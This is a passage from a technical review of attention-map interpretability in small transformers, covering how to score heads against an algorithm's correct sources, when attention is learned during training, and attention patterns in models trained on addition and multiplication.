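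A model can answer incorrectly even when its attention map scores perfectly against the required algorithm. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* includes experiments on the N-back task, where a model must tell whether the current letter matches the letter N places earlier. The study took 720 trained models with one attention layer, no residual stream and no further processing, and replaced their attention with a fixed mix of the two relevant positions. The models still could not tell matches from mismatches. Their sensitivity, which is 0 for pure guessing, stayed within 0.07 of zero. Both letters reached the output, but adding a separate contribution from each isn't enough to tell whether they are the same. Models like these need a better computation after the attention step, which no attention map would show.

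### When several heads share the work

A model with several heads can divide the sources among them. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer models with eight heads on strings of 16 random bits followed by 16 output bits. Each output bit depends on whether three particular input bits contain an odd number of ones. A fixed matrix, which serves as Ω, specifies the three inputs for each output. They examined a sudden drop in the loss on a single output bit and found that two heads had jointly learned that bit's row of the matrix.

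In the moving-window sum, one head might put all its weight on position 4 and another all its weight on position 5. Each would have an APM of 1 for that output, yet neither could produce the sum alone. If we scored each head by the smaller of its two source weights instead, both would score 0, and we might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't read the right positions. We can avoid both problems by listing the weight each head gives to each source and checking that every source gets weight from at least one head.

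Averaging APM over heads hides how the heads differ. A model with one perfect head and three heads that always attend to the separator has a mean APM of 0.25, and so does a model whose four heads each put a quarter of their weight on the correct sources and scatter the rest. Showing only the best head can leave out part of how a model does the task. Han and Ghoshdastidar also trained four-head models to recognise strings that contain both of two symbols, which a single head in their design can't do. Their main plot for this task shows only the head with the largest gap, so readers need the appendix, which shows all the heads, to see how the model covers both symbols.

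The numbering of heads is also arbitrary. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, studied sequences in which the next token depends on several groups of earlier positions. They defined an ideal attention pattern for each group and assigned each pattern its own head. Any head can learn any of these patterns, so we have to match heads to patterns in each trained model before scoring them. Choosing the best match raises the score even for heads with random attention, so the chance baseline should come from applying the same matching to untrained models.

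### What to report

The most useful numbers are the weights each head puts on each correct source, listed for each target position alongside the weight expected by chance. A single APM is fine as a summary, but it can hide a complete failure on part of the task. If a one-head model put 0.85 of its weight on the correct sources for 15 of 16 outputs and none for the last, its APM would still be about 0.80.

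Averages over inputs have the same weakness. An average of 0.8 could come from a head that puts 0.8 of its weight on the correct sources in every sequence, or from one that puts all of it there in 80% of sequences and none in the rest. In the second case, the sequences where the head misses may share some feature that the written algorithm ignores. A histogram of the scores would show the difference, and so would separating the sequences the model answers correctly from those it gets wrong.

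The spread over training seeds (the random starting points) deserves as much attention. Baherwani and colleagues found that models with different seeds learned the rows of the matrix in different orders and at different times, so a score from one half-trained model may be a poor guide to another's. Han and Ghoshdastidar report the mean and standard deviation over 50 seeds, which takes little compute with models this small. Taking the best of four runs, as Weiss and colleagues did, can show that a model of a given size can solve a task, but not what such a model usually learns.

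### Ω belongs to an algorithm

A low score means that the map doesn't fit the algorithm we wrote down. The model may be using another one. Even the moving-window sum has a second solution. From the third output on, the model could take the previous output, subtract the input that has left the window, and add the new one:

$$y_i = (y_{i-1} - x_{i-2} + x_i) \bmod 17$$

For the inputs 5, 9 and 14, the third output would be 14 − 5 + 14 = 23, which leaves a remainder of 6, as before. To compute the fifth output this way, the model would read positions 3 and 5, since the previous output is already at the target position. A head that split its weight equally between those positions would have an APM of 0.5 for that output under our Ω, even though the model never made a mistake.

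Gopalani and Hu's models read the two neighbouring inputs in the moving-window sum, but their prefix-sum model adds the current input to the previous total instead of rereading every input. The choice of Ω therefore matters for the prefix-sum model. The obvious Ω contains every input up to the current one. If the model gives half its attention to each of its two sources, it would score 0.5 under this Ω on every output from the second on. Uniform attention would also score 0.5 on the last output, because 16 of the 32 visible positions are inputs, so the score there wouldn't distinguish a model with a precise, correct method from one that hadn't learned where to read.

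A single algorithm may also allow more than one map. The previous total is the token at the target position, so the residual stream there already contains it. A head could therefore put all its weight on the current input, and the model would still have both values.

The same problem appears within a single model on the reversal task. Weiss and colleagues' program uses the sequence length to find the mirror-image position, and it calculates that length with a head that attends equally to every position. Their trained model's second layer matched the program, but its first-layer head gave more weight to the last position. That could work just as well, since the last position's index gives the length directly. On sorting, some of their one-layer models had nearly uniform attention instead of the predicted map.

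It makes sense, then, to write down every algorithm we can think of and score the map against each. The scores are most informative at targets where the algorithms need different sources, such as positions 3 and 4 for the fifth output above. The algorithm that matches best may depend on the random seed. In Yüksel and colleagues' basic task, training consistently produced one head per group, even though other ways of dividing the work would have fitted the data. When they made the groups overlap, several solutions became possible, and the starting weights could influence which one the model learned.

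We should be more sceptical of a high score if Ω came from the trained map. When a model has to count how often each element occurs in a list, we would expect each output to attend to every position that holds that element. In the first layer of Gopalani and Hu's model, each output instead attends mostly to its own position. They measured the APM for that layer only, because its pattern was the clearest and most consistent across runs. Their score is reasonable for tracking when the model settles into its final pattern, but it doesn't show whether that pattern is the right one for counting. If we can find Ω only by looking at trained models, we can at least choose it from one group of seeds and test it on another.

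## When in training do target positions start attending to the right sources?

In the moving-window sum, attention starts moving to the correct sources well before the model's answers improve. Gopalani and Hu tracked their one-layer, one-head model's APM, the share of its attention weight on the correct sources, throughout training. The APM climbed steadily from near 0 to near 0.8, while the next-token loss stayed nearly flat for a long stretch and then dropped suddenly to its best value. Between steps 50 and 150, the APM rose noticeably even though the loss barely changed.

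### What the model does on the plateau

During this loss plateau, the model already gets the first output right, because that output is a copy of the first input. After that it mostly repeats itself, and about 50 steps into training, roughly 80% of its outputs are the same as the next one. The vectors at the output positions also become nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means two vectors point the same way). They only become parallel after the attention step, so the head seems to deliver much the same information to every output position, although each one needs a different pair of inputs.

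Models also reach partial solutions on other tasks. A model rearranging a list outputs the right elements in the wrong order, and a model adding two four-digit numbers correctly predicts only the leading digit of the sum, which is always 0 or 1. Copying and reversing have very short loss plateaus. When Gopalani and Hu made every output equal to the first input, the plateau disappeared.

The APM can rise while the loss stays flat, perhaps partly because one input alone barely helps predict the sum of two inputs modulo 17. A model that reads neither input can reach a loss of about 2.83 on an output, and a model that reads exactly one can reach ln 16, or about 2.77. Learning half of the routing therefore lowers the loss by only about 2%, and nearly all the benefit comes once the model has both inputs and can combine them. This doesn't explain why the attention itself moves slowly, which Gopalani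 and Hu leave as an open question.

### Changing the attention during training

The early rise in APM might have been a side effect of something else, so Gopalani and Hu intervened on the attention map during training. From a chosen step onwards, they multiplied the weights on the correct sources by a constant for every output except the first.

With a constant of 10 from the start, the model converged sooner, and the cosine similarity peaked only briefly, at about 0.6. Starting the intervention at step 25, 50 or 75 also helped, and the similarity fell immediately. With constants of 0.5 and 0.2, the model took much longer to converge and kept repeating tokens throughout the longer plateau.

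In a second experiment, they copied parts of a trained model into a new one, froze them, and trained the rest from scratch. Freezing the query and key weights, along with the embeddings and the normalisation step before attention, gave the new model the correct attention map from the start. It learned the task much faster, with no significant plateau. Freezing the value and output matrices as well made learning slightly faster. But the plateau remained when they instead froze the trained MLP, or the embeddings together with the output layer.

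These results are good evidence that learning where to read takes most of the training time in this setup. Once the correct map is in place, the other layers quickly learn to add the two numbers. The comparison with the MLP is a little unfair, though, because the trained MLP was fitted to inputs from the old embeddings and value matrix, and a new model with random embeddings produces different inputs. The MLP's failure to help is therefore weaker evidence than the success of the frozen queries and keys.

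The experiments also don't test whether a finished model depends on the positions it attends to, because every intervention took place during training and the outcome was how fast the model learned. Pushing attention towards the correct sources could speed up training even if a model trained without the push would have learned a different algorithm.

Gopalani and Hu found the plateau with both linear and softmax attention, and it lasted longer with softmax. It also appeared in models with more heads or layers, and when they replaced Adam, the usual training algorithm, with plain stochastic gradient descent.

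### Sparsity, context length and chance

Baherwani and colleagues tried a similar intervention on models with softmax attention. They added a constant $c$ to the scores of the correct sources before the softmax, which multiplies the weight of each correct source by $e^c$ relative to the wrong ones. In their linear map task, where each of the 16 output bits gives the parity of three input bits, the total loss normally falls in sudden drops as the model learns the sources for one output bit after another. With the added constant, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

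They then varied the number of input bits and how many of them each output needed. With 8 input bits, the models could learn any version of the task. With 16, they had trouble learning it when each output needed about half of the bits. With 32, they learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output needed one bit or all of them.

Output bits that depend on about half of the input bits are the hardest to learn, probably because they have the most possible source sets. There are 16 ways to choose one bit out of 16 and only one way to choose all of them, but there are 12,870 ways to choose eight. For 16 bits out of 32, there are about 600 million. A model that reads all but one of the relevant bits can also do no better than guess, so it isn't surprising that the loss on each output bit falls all at once.

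A long context can cause problems even when the pattern is simple. Baherwani and colleagues also trained four-layer models on cellular automata, which are rows of coloured cells that change step by step. A lookup table determines each cell's new colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The model sees several rows generated with one of 256 tables, and must infer the table and predict the following rows. However long the rows are, the correct sources for each cell include the cell at the same position in the previous row and its two neighbours.

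Plateaus lasted longer when rows were longer, and with 512 cells per row no model made progress in 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues raised the attention scores of the correct window, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at every row length. They kept the number of tokens per batch constant, so models with longer rows also saw fewer sequences at each step. That could account for some of the delay, but raising the scores removed the delay without changing the batches, which suggests that attention was the main obstacle. Changing the number of lookup tables or colours mostly had no effect on the plateau.

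The random seed also affects when and in what order a model learns the output bits of the linear map. Baherwani and colleagues found the same unpredictability in Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. They tested ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, on completing a repeated string. Some of the smaller models never learned to do it. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models learned it, but at different points in training.

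In these language models, too, attention was the last part to develop. Copying the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint into the previous one recovered most of the improvement. However, later checkpoints are only 1,000 steps apart, so the other layers may have been almost ready at the earlier checkpoint. The experiment doesn't show how long they took to develop.

More heads made learning faster on both synthetic tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head learns its pattern independently, so a model with more heads has more chances to learn the right one. Adding layers didn't help in the same way. Models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn the linear map in 10,000 steps, though a single layer was enough. In both tasks the correct sources depend only on position, and Baherwani and colleagues caution that heads selecting sources by content may behave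 differently.

### What determines the order

The output bits of the linear map are equally hard to learn and don't depend on one another, so the model learns them in a random order. The order is more predictable when some sources matter more than others, as in the groups of earlier positions that Yüksel and colleagues used.

In one model with three heads and three groups, all the heads attended mainly to the most important group by step 60. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended mainly to a different group. A head's attention map from halfway through training may therefore show it attending to a group that it will later leave for another. When Yüksel and colleagues made the groups equally important, the model learned one of them first, by chance, and then the other two together. With less training data, the process stopped early, and a model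 trained on 600 sequences put most of its attention on the first two groups and very little on the third.

The order can also be fixed because one step depends on another. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) studies a retrieval task in which the model has to follow a chain of pairs. Given the pairs C D, B C and A B, followed by the query A, it must go from A to B to C to D. Each input contains four such chains, mixed together, and the symbols are random vectors that change with every input.

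Muşat trained 64 models with one to eight layers on each of two versions of the task. In one version, the model had to output only the end of each chain. In the other, it had to output every symbol along the way, which Muşat calls an implicit curriculum because the model gets credit for the easy steps before it can do the hard ones.

Without the curriculum, all 64 models failed on chains of three steps, with a final error above 0.7. A model that identified the four possible answers but couldn't match them to their chains would get an error of 0.75 by outputting their average. With the curriculum, models with enough layers could learn chains of five steps. In every run, the error fell below 0.5 for each symbol in chain order, starting with the first.

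Muşat followed one model to see what its heads were doing. The model had 24 layers, with one head per layer and no MLPs, and was trained on four-step chains.

| When it emerged | Layer of the head | What the model could now retrieve |
|---|---|---|
| After about 450 of 800 epochs | 14 and 21, working together | B |
| Soon afterwards | 22 | C |
| Next | 23 | D |
| Much later than layer 23 | 24 | E |

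The heads in layers 14 and 21 form an induction head. Typically, the first head of such a pair stores at each position which token came before it. The second can then find the position whose stored token matches the current one and copy the token at that position. The later heads in Muşat's model reused this mechanism, so they depended on it forming first.

The order of the errors was the same in all 64 runs with the curriculum, but the order of the heads comes from one model. The layers involved also vary between models. Muşat trained three 12-layer models on three-step chains, and their circuits all began with a head that linked the two symbols in each pair but were very different after that. The failures without the curriculum came after 10,000 steps of one training recipe, so longer training or other settings might still work.

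Stacked heads sometimes emerge together. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, trained transformers on a recall task that amounts to a single link of Muşat's chain. The task takes two layers of attention, and the model learned both in one sudden transition. In Muşat's model, the heads in layers 14 and 21 also appeared together. Neither head in such a pair is much use without the other. Heads can emerge in sequence only where an earlier head already improves some answers by itself, which the curriculum ensured in Muşat's task.

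### Does the output layer have to learn first?

So far attention has looked like the slow part. Han and Ghoshdastidar show that it may be unable to start until the output layer has learned something. Their main model has one head and has to decide whether a string contains a particular symbol, which it isn't told in advance. It computes

$$f = \sum_i \beta_i \gamma_i - 1$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the total attention on symbol $i$ and $\beta_i$ is the output weight for that symbol. A positive result means "yes". The attention depends on a learned score $\alpha_i$ for each symbol, and differentiating the formula shows how much a change in that score would change the result:

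$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_i} = \gamma_i \Big(\beta_i - \sum_j \beta_j \gamma_j\Big)$$

If all the output weights are equal, the bracket is zero for every symbol. Moving attention from one symbol to another then does not change the answer, so training does not move it. Attention can start to change only once the output weights differ, and it can learn to focus on the right source only once those differences favour the target symbol.

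Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that if this model starts with uniform attention, takes one training step on the attention and then trains only the output weights, there is some target symbol it can't learn well, whatever its initial output weights. They also prove that the model can learn every target symbol to any accuracy if all weights start at zero and training takes one step on the output weights, then one on the attention, and then finishes training the output weights.

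They also ran experiments comparing training orders, starting from random weights. The table gives average test accuracy over 50 seeds for three yes-or-no tasks.

| What they trained, in order | String contains a symbol | String contains both of two symbols (four heads) | First and last symbols match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
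| Output only | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Attention, then output | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Output, attention, output | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

On the middle task, unlike the others, training the attention alone works about as well as the three-phase order, and neither matches ordinary training, which updates the attention and output weights together. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that with four heads and random output weights, some head may already favour one of the target symbols by chance, so its attention can start learning immediately. They expect the order to matter most in narrow, shallow models. Even with a single head, when they trained both parts together on matching the first and last symbols, the output weights were ahead only very briefly, and the attention finished learning first.

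The findings that attention is learned late and that it is the bottleneck are compatible. Gopalani and Hu gave their model a finished attention map, whereas the impossibility result is about a model that has to learn its map before its output weights. If attention starts last and takes longest to learn, giving the model a correct map will save most of the training time.

If attention has to wait for the later layers, Gopalani and Hu's frozen, trained MLP should have shortened the plateau, but it didn't. This is probably because the two studies divide the model differently. Han and Ghoshdastidar's output weights combine the value matrix with the output layer, so they cover everything that happens to a token after the head attends to it. When Gopalani and Hu froze only the MLP, the value matrix was still random, and attention still lacked a useful signal. A fairer test would freeze everything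 except the queries and keys.

Zucchet and colleagues found the delayed start and the slow progress in the same equations. In their simplified model, the answer depends on only one of $T$ tokens, each a vector with $d$ entries. Let $w$ measure how well the model has learned to transform the relevant token, and let $\Delta a$ be the lead of that token's attention score over the others. Both start at zero, and early in training they grow at the rates

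$$\dot{w} \approx \frac{1 + \Delta a}{\sqrt{d}\,T}, \qquad \dot{\Delta a} \approx \frac{w}{\sqrt{d}\,T}$$

At first, $w$ grows but $\Delta a$ doesn't, because its rate is proportional to $w$. Once $w$ is above zero, $w$ and $\Delta a$ speed up each other's growth, which produces the sudden drop in the loss. Both rates also shrink as the context gets longer, because uniform attention gives the relevant token only $1/T$ of the weight. In simulations of this model, doubling the context roughly doubled the plateau. In small transformers with ordinary attention, the plateau grew somewhat more slowly with length, as about $T^{0.8}$. Repeating the relevant token within the context shortened the plateau in both the simulations and the transformers.

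The results so far, most clearly Gopalani and Hu's, describe models that can't succeed by memorising. When a model trains repeatedly on a small dataset, the delay can be much longer. Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026), in *Grokking as Structural Inference*, argue that the MLP can then memorise the answers before the attention has found the right sources. The training loss falls almost to zero, which leaves the attention with almost no gradient to learn from until weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) has weakened the memorised solution. In that setting, an attention map extracted as soon as the training loss is low may come from a model that hasn't yet learned which sources to attend to.

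## What do the maps show in addition and multiplication?

For addition, attention maps show which columns of digits the model reads for each answer digit, and a column missing from the map can show which sums the model will get wrong. Multiplication maps are harder to read because later heads read digits that earlier heads have stored at other positions.

### One sum by hand

In 57 + 68 = 125, with one token per digit, the tens digit of the answer depends on 5, 6 and the carry from 7 + 8. A model that writes the answer from left to right has to compute each carry before it writes the digits to the right. In modular addition, each number is usually a single token, so there are no digit columns.

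| Token at the target position | Next output | Digits in its own column | Digits that settle the carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| = | 1 | none | 5 and 6, then 7 and 8 if needed |
| 1 | 2 | 5 and 6 | 7 and 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 and 8 | none |

When the tens digits are 5 and 6, their sum is already more than 9, so the units don't affect the first output digit. In 57 + 48, the tens digits add up to exactly 9, so the model has to use the units to determine whether the total reaches 100.

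Suppose one head reads each answer digit's own column and another reads the column to its right. The first head puts its weight on 5 and 6 in the row labelled 1, and on 7 and 8 in the row labelled 2. Within each number, its bright cells move one cell to the right with each row, so the map shows two staircases. The second head has the same two staircases one row higher, because it reads each column one step earlier.

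### The double staircase

*Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) examines a one-layer model with three heads that adds two five-digit numbers. For most answer digits, at the position just before the digit appears, the third head attends to the digit's own column, the second head attends one column to the right, and the first head attends two columns to the right.

The hundreds digit of 54321 + 77779 = 132100 needs all three heads. The hundreds column gives 3 + 7 = 10, which leaves 0. The tens digits add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if there is a carry from the units, which there is because 1 + 9 = 10. The carry from the tens then changes the hundreds digit from 0 to 1.

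None of the heads reads three columns to the right. In 445 + 555 = 1000, the tens and hundreds both add up to 9, so whether the answer has a 1 in the thousands column depends on the units, which the model doesn't read at that point. Quirke and Barez predicted from their analysis that the model would do badly on such sums, and it did, even though they had added more of them to the training data. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so two neighbouring columns both do so in only about one sum in a hundred, and errors on these sums would barely lower overall accuracy.

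Quirke and Barez also tested the reading by ablation. Blanking the model's internal values at any of the six positions from the equals sign to the tens digit of the answer raised the average loss to between 0.32 and 1.18, while blanking the other positions left it at 0.07. When they removed only the heads' output at one of those six positions, the model usually got only the next answer digit wrong. On sums without carries, removing the third head raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, but removing either of the others raised it only to 0.08. An appendix numbers the important head differently and gives a loss of 4.7, so the exact figures are uncertain, but in both versions a single head does nearly all the basic addition.

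How the model combines the three results is less certain. Quirke and Barez suggest, but didn't test, that the MLP has memorised a table with 60 entries, one for each combination of ten possible results from the third head, three from the second (a carry, a sum of 9 or neither) and two from the first. They also didn't work out how the model computes the first two answer digits, which it learns faster than the middle ones.

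How tidy the map is depends partly on the number of heads. Models with two or four heads can also learn the task, but in the two-head model a single head attends to several pairs of digits at once, and in the four-head model two heads have identical staircases. Quirke and Barez chose three heads because that gave the clearest separation. The staircases seem robust, since they also appeared in models for 10- and 15-digit sums and in a second five-digit model with a different random seed and training algorithm, which failed on the same chains of carries as the first.

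### Handling carries in a second layer

In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) trained two-layer models with two heads per layer on three-digit sums. The models have no causal mask. Each input ends in three equals signs, and the model outputs the three answer digits at those positions, all at once. All six models, each trained from a different random start, reached perfect accuracy.

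In the first layer, each digit's position attends to the digit in the same column of the other number. The residual stream at that position already holds its own digit, so it now has both. When Kruthoff removed the original digit, accuracy fell to 0.13. Information about a column's sum is then available to the second layer at either of the column's two digits. In the model whose maps Kruthoff plotted, one head brings each output position information from the column to its right, which may produce a carry. The other head helps to bring information from the output position's own column.

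In each run, one second-layer head, which Kruthoff calls the decision head, mattered more than the other. The table shows how often, on average, the six models got the hundreds digit right after either that head or the final MLP was removed.

| Removed part | No carries anywhere in the sum | Tens column produces a carry |
|---|---|---|
| Decision head | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Final MLP | 0.90 | 0.14 |

Without the decision head, the model wrongly adds a carry in about half of the sums that don't need one. Without the MLP, it usually leaves out a carry that is needed, and in the last cell of the table nearly all the wrong digits are exactly one too low. The head therefore helps to determine whether a carry is needed, and the MLP adds it. An attention map couldn't have shown the MLP's role. However, the results for the decision head varied a lot between runs, and for some other model settings removing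 the whole MLP damaged every type of sum. In those settings, Kruthoff had to identify the particular neurons that add the carry.

The carry head reads from different positions depending on where the sum has carries, so Kruthoff plotted separate maps for five types of sum instead of averaging over all sums.

Staircases also appear in much larger models. Kruthoff found at least partial ones in 190 heads of Llemma 7B, a language model specialised in mathematics. The model got 87% of a set of four-digit sums right, but removing two of these heads reduced its accuracy to 30%. The staircase shape helped narrow the search, but only removing heads could show which ones mattered most.

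### Numbering positions by column

In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) made the columns easier to find. Their models write the answer backwards, units first, and all digits in the same column share a position number. In 57 + 68 = 521 (125 backwards), the 7, the 8 and the answer's 5 share one position number, and the 5, the 6 and the answer's 2 share another.

A one-layer transformer needs some position information to add correctly. Cho and colleagues proved that without it, the model must give the same first output for 57 + 68 and 75 + 86, because the two prompts contain the same tokens and both end with the equals sign. The correct first outputs are the units digits, 5 and 1.

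A one-layer, two-head transformer built by hand adds correctly. Its first head attends to the two digits in the same column as the next answer digit. Its second head attends to all three digits in the column the model has just finished, including the answer digit, to detect whether that column produced a carry.

| Token at the target position | Next output | Digits the first head reads | Digits the second head reads | Calculation |
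|---|---|---|---|---|
| = | 5 | 7 and 8 | none | 7 + 8 = 15, write 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 and 6 | 7, 8 and the answer's 5 | 5 + 6 + 1 = 12, write 2 |
| 2 | 1 | none | 5, 6 and the answer's 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

The second head needs the answer digit because two digits that add up to 9 produce a carry only if they receive one. If the column's digits are $a$ and $b$, the answer digit is $c$, and the carries in and out are $x$ and $y$, then

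$$a + b + x = c + 10y, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a + b - c = 10y - x$$

The difference $a + b - c$ is 9 or 10 if the column produces a carry, and −1 or 0 if it doesn't. In the units column of the example, 7 + 8 − 5 = 10, and in the tens column, 5 + 6 − 2 = 9, so both produce a carry. The model only has to look at the last finished column, however long the chain of carries is. The five-digit model of Quirke and Barez can't use this method because it writes the answer from the leftmost digit.

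Cho and colleagues then trained a one-layer, two-head model on sums of up to five digits and averaged its maps over 10,000 six-digit sums. The two maps closely resembled those of the hand-built model. One head attended to the two digits in the next column and the other to the three digits in the last one.

The hand-built model also shows that a perfect head can have an imperfect attention score. Its heads put as much weight on a start marker as on each relevant digit, so the marker usually gets a third of the first head's weight and a quarter of the second's. The marker contributes a value of zero and acts as an attention sink when there is nothing to read. If we didn't count it as a correct source, the APM (the share of attention on the correct sources) would usually be 0.67 for the first head and 0.75 for the second.

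Apart from the resemblance, the evidence for the trained model's algorithm is behavioural. One-layer models with four heads, trained on sums of up to 30 digits, had a median accuracy above 95% on 200-digit sums. We would expect this from a rule that works column by column, and it would be hard to explain by memorisation. But the maps come from different models, and Cho and colleagues didn't remove either head to test its supposed role.

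### Adding many numbers at once

When a model adds more than two numbers, the map should change with the size of the problem. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) plots the attention of a six-layer model adding eleven numbers. One head's map has eleven diagonal lines, one for each number, so the head attends to a whole column of digits at every step.

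Cho and colleagues also trained models to use a scratchpad, where they write a running total after each number. In a one-layer model with a scratchpad, each head read only a small, fixed number of positions at most steps, typically one digit in the next number to be added and one in the last running total. This model also differed from the one without a scratchpad in size and position encoding, so the maps alone don't show how much of the change was due to the scratchpad. The accuracy results are clearer evidence of the scratchpad's effect. With each of three position encodings, Cho and colleagues found that six-layer models could handle more numbers and longer numbers than they were trained on only if they had the scratchpad.

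### Why multiplication is harder

In multiplication, the products of many different digit pairs contribute to the same answer digit. If $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the units digits of the two numbers, $a_1$ and $b_1$ the tens digits, and so on, then

$$\hat c_k = r_{k-1} + \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j, \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{\hat c_k}{10} \right\rfloor$$

Here $c_k$ is the answer digit, $r_k$ is the carry, and $\hat c_k$ is the column's total, including the carry into it. For two four-digit numbers, $c_0$ depends on one digit product, $c_2$ on six, $c_3$ on ten and $c_6$ on all sixteen.

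In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer models with four heads per layer to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers, with all numbers written units digit first. Ordinary training on questions and answers gave less than 1% accuracy on whole products, although about 81% of individual digits were right. A model with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

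The same small architecture reached 100% accuracy with implicit chain-of-thought training. At first, every training example includes the intermediate steps, such as partial products and running totals, between the question and the answer. After each pass through the data, the method removes another eight tokens from the start of these steps, until none are left and the model has to compute them internally.

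### How the successful model gathers the digits

Bai and colleagues averaged the successful model's attention maps over 1,000 unseen products. In the first layer, once digits from both numbers are visible, each head at each position attends to only one pair of digits, one from each number. It stores information about the pair in the residual stream at that position, long before the model uses it. In the second layer, the target position reads from several of these positions to collect the pairs for the next answer digit. Bai and colleagues call the storage positions cache sites and the two-layer pattern an attention tree.

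Their main example is $c_2$, the hundreds digit. In 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, the digits $a_0, a_1, a_2$ are 1, 3, 3 and $b_0, b_1, b_2$ are 5, 1, 0. The three products in the hundreds column are 3 × 5, 3 × 1 and 1 × 0, which add up to 18. The tens column adds up to 15 + 1 = 16 and receives no carry from the units, so it passes on 1. This carry brings the hundreds total to 19, so $c_2$ is 9.

The target position holds $c_1$, the answer digit before $c_2$. One second-layer head reads from the positions of $b_0$, $b_2$ and $c_1$, and another reads from those of $b_3$, a separator and $c_0$. The table lists the stored pairs that Bai and colleagues identify at four of these positions, with their products in this example.

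| Position the second layer reads | Digit there | Pairs the first layer stored there | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b_0$ | 5 | $a_2$ and $b_0$ | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| $b_2$ | 0 | $a_1$ and $b_1$; $a_0$ and $b_2$ | 3 × 1 = 3; 1 × 0 = 0 |
| $b_3$ | 5 | $a_0$ and $b_1$ | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| $c_0$ | 5 | $a_1$ and $b_0$; $a_0$ and $b_1$ | 3 × 5 = 15; 1 × 1 = 1 |

The second-layer map on its own could mislead us into thinking that the model had learned the wrong sources. It shows attention to the position of the thousands digit $b_3$, which can't affect the hundreds digit of the product, and to the separator, which isn't a digit. None of the second-layer attention listed here goes to $a_0$, $a_1$ or $a_2$, although the answer depends on all three. The model picks up the digits it needs from the positions where the first layer stored them.

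A score would be misleading in the same way. Suppose we list the six digits that $c_2$ depends on as the correct sources, and each second-layer head splits its weight equally between its three positions. The first head would have an APM of 0.67 and the second an APM of 0, even though the second collects the digits needed for the carry.

We can read the two layers together by looking up the first-layer row for each position that the second layer attends to. If a second-layer head gives $c_0$ a weight of 1/3, and a first-layer head at $c_0$ gives $a_1$ and $b_0$ a weight of 1/2 each, then each digit has a weight of $1/3 \times 1/2 = 1/6$ along this route. Summing these products over all intermediate positions gives a combined map for that pair of heads. This map is only a rough guide because it leaves out what the heads copy and what the MLP between them does.

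The product $a_0 b_0$ is missing from the table, and Bai and colleagues are unsure how the model obtains it. They suggest that the model may reuse digits fetched at various positions, or that a second-layer head may read $a_0$ with a small weight. The model may not need the product at this point. The tens products add up to 16 and the tens digit of the answer is 6, so the carry from the units was 0. This carry is never more than 8, so comparing the last digit of the tens sum with the tens digit of the answer always determines it. One of the second-layer heads reads the position of $c_1$, but the map can't show whether the model uses this shortcut.

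### Evidence beyond the multiplication map

A head that attends to two digits outputs a weighted sum of their value vectors. Bai and colleagues show that these outputs form nested clusters, with a cluster for each value of one digit containing smaller clusters for each value of the other. The digits therefore remain distinguishable, but a later component still has to multiply them.

To check whether the model had the necessary total, Bai and colleagues trained linear probes to predict $\hat c_k$ from the residual stream after the second layer's attention and before its MLP. The probes predicted it much more accurately in the successful model than in the one with ordinary training. The information is therefore present at the right stage, but a probe can't show that the model uses it. The probes tested only the column totals, not whether individual products are stored at the positions in the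 table.

In their other test, Bai and colleagues replaced one digit of the question at random and measured how much the model's scores for each answer digit changed, using 1,000 examples for each combination. In the successful model, each answer digit responded to the input digits it should depend on. In the other model, the middle answer digits didn't respond properly to the earlier digits of the question. The test shows that the successful model uses the right digits, but not that they travel by the route in the attention maps. To show the route, the researchers would have had to block the storage positions or change what those positions hold, and they report no such experiment.

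A third model shows that the tree isn't the only solution. Bai and colleagues trained it without written working, but with an additional loss that trained two second-layer heads to make $\hat c_k$ available to a linear probe. The model reached 99% accuracy. Its first-layer heads also attended to pairs of digits, but one of its second-layer heads attended to all the digits the answer depended on at once, so we could read the correct sources from that head's map without looking at the first layer.

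### Is long-range dependency to blame?

Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training fails because the model never learns the long-range dependencies that multiplication requires. The model soon learns $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_7$, and later $c_2$, but never learns $c_3$ to $c_6$.

In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) disputes this diagnosis. Long multiplication on paper only combines neighbouring digits, so Wei argues that the long-range dependency comes from writing the numbers in a line and giving them to a transformer. Wei calls the dependency a "mirage" if another layout and architecture remove it and allow a simpler rule that generalises better.

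Wei demonstrates this with binary numbers on a two-dimensional grid. Each cell starts with the product of one bit from each number. At every step, the products move diagonally towards the first column, where each cell passes its carry to the next. A small network with 321 parameters learns to update each cell from its immediate neighbours. After training on numbers of two to six bits, it got every tested product right for numbers of up to 4,096 bits. Transformers with 6,625 parameters learned the individual steps on the same grid perfectly, but failed on larger grids when they had to apply the steps repeatedly.

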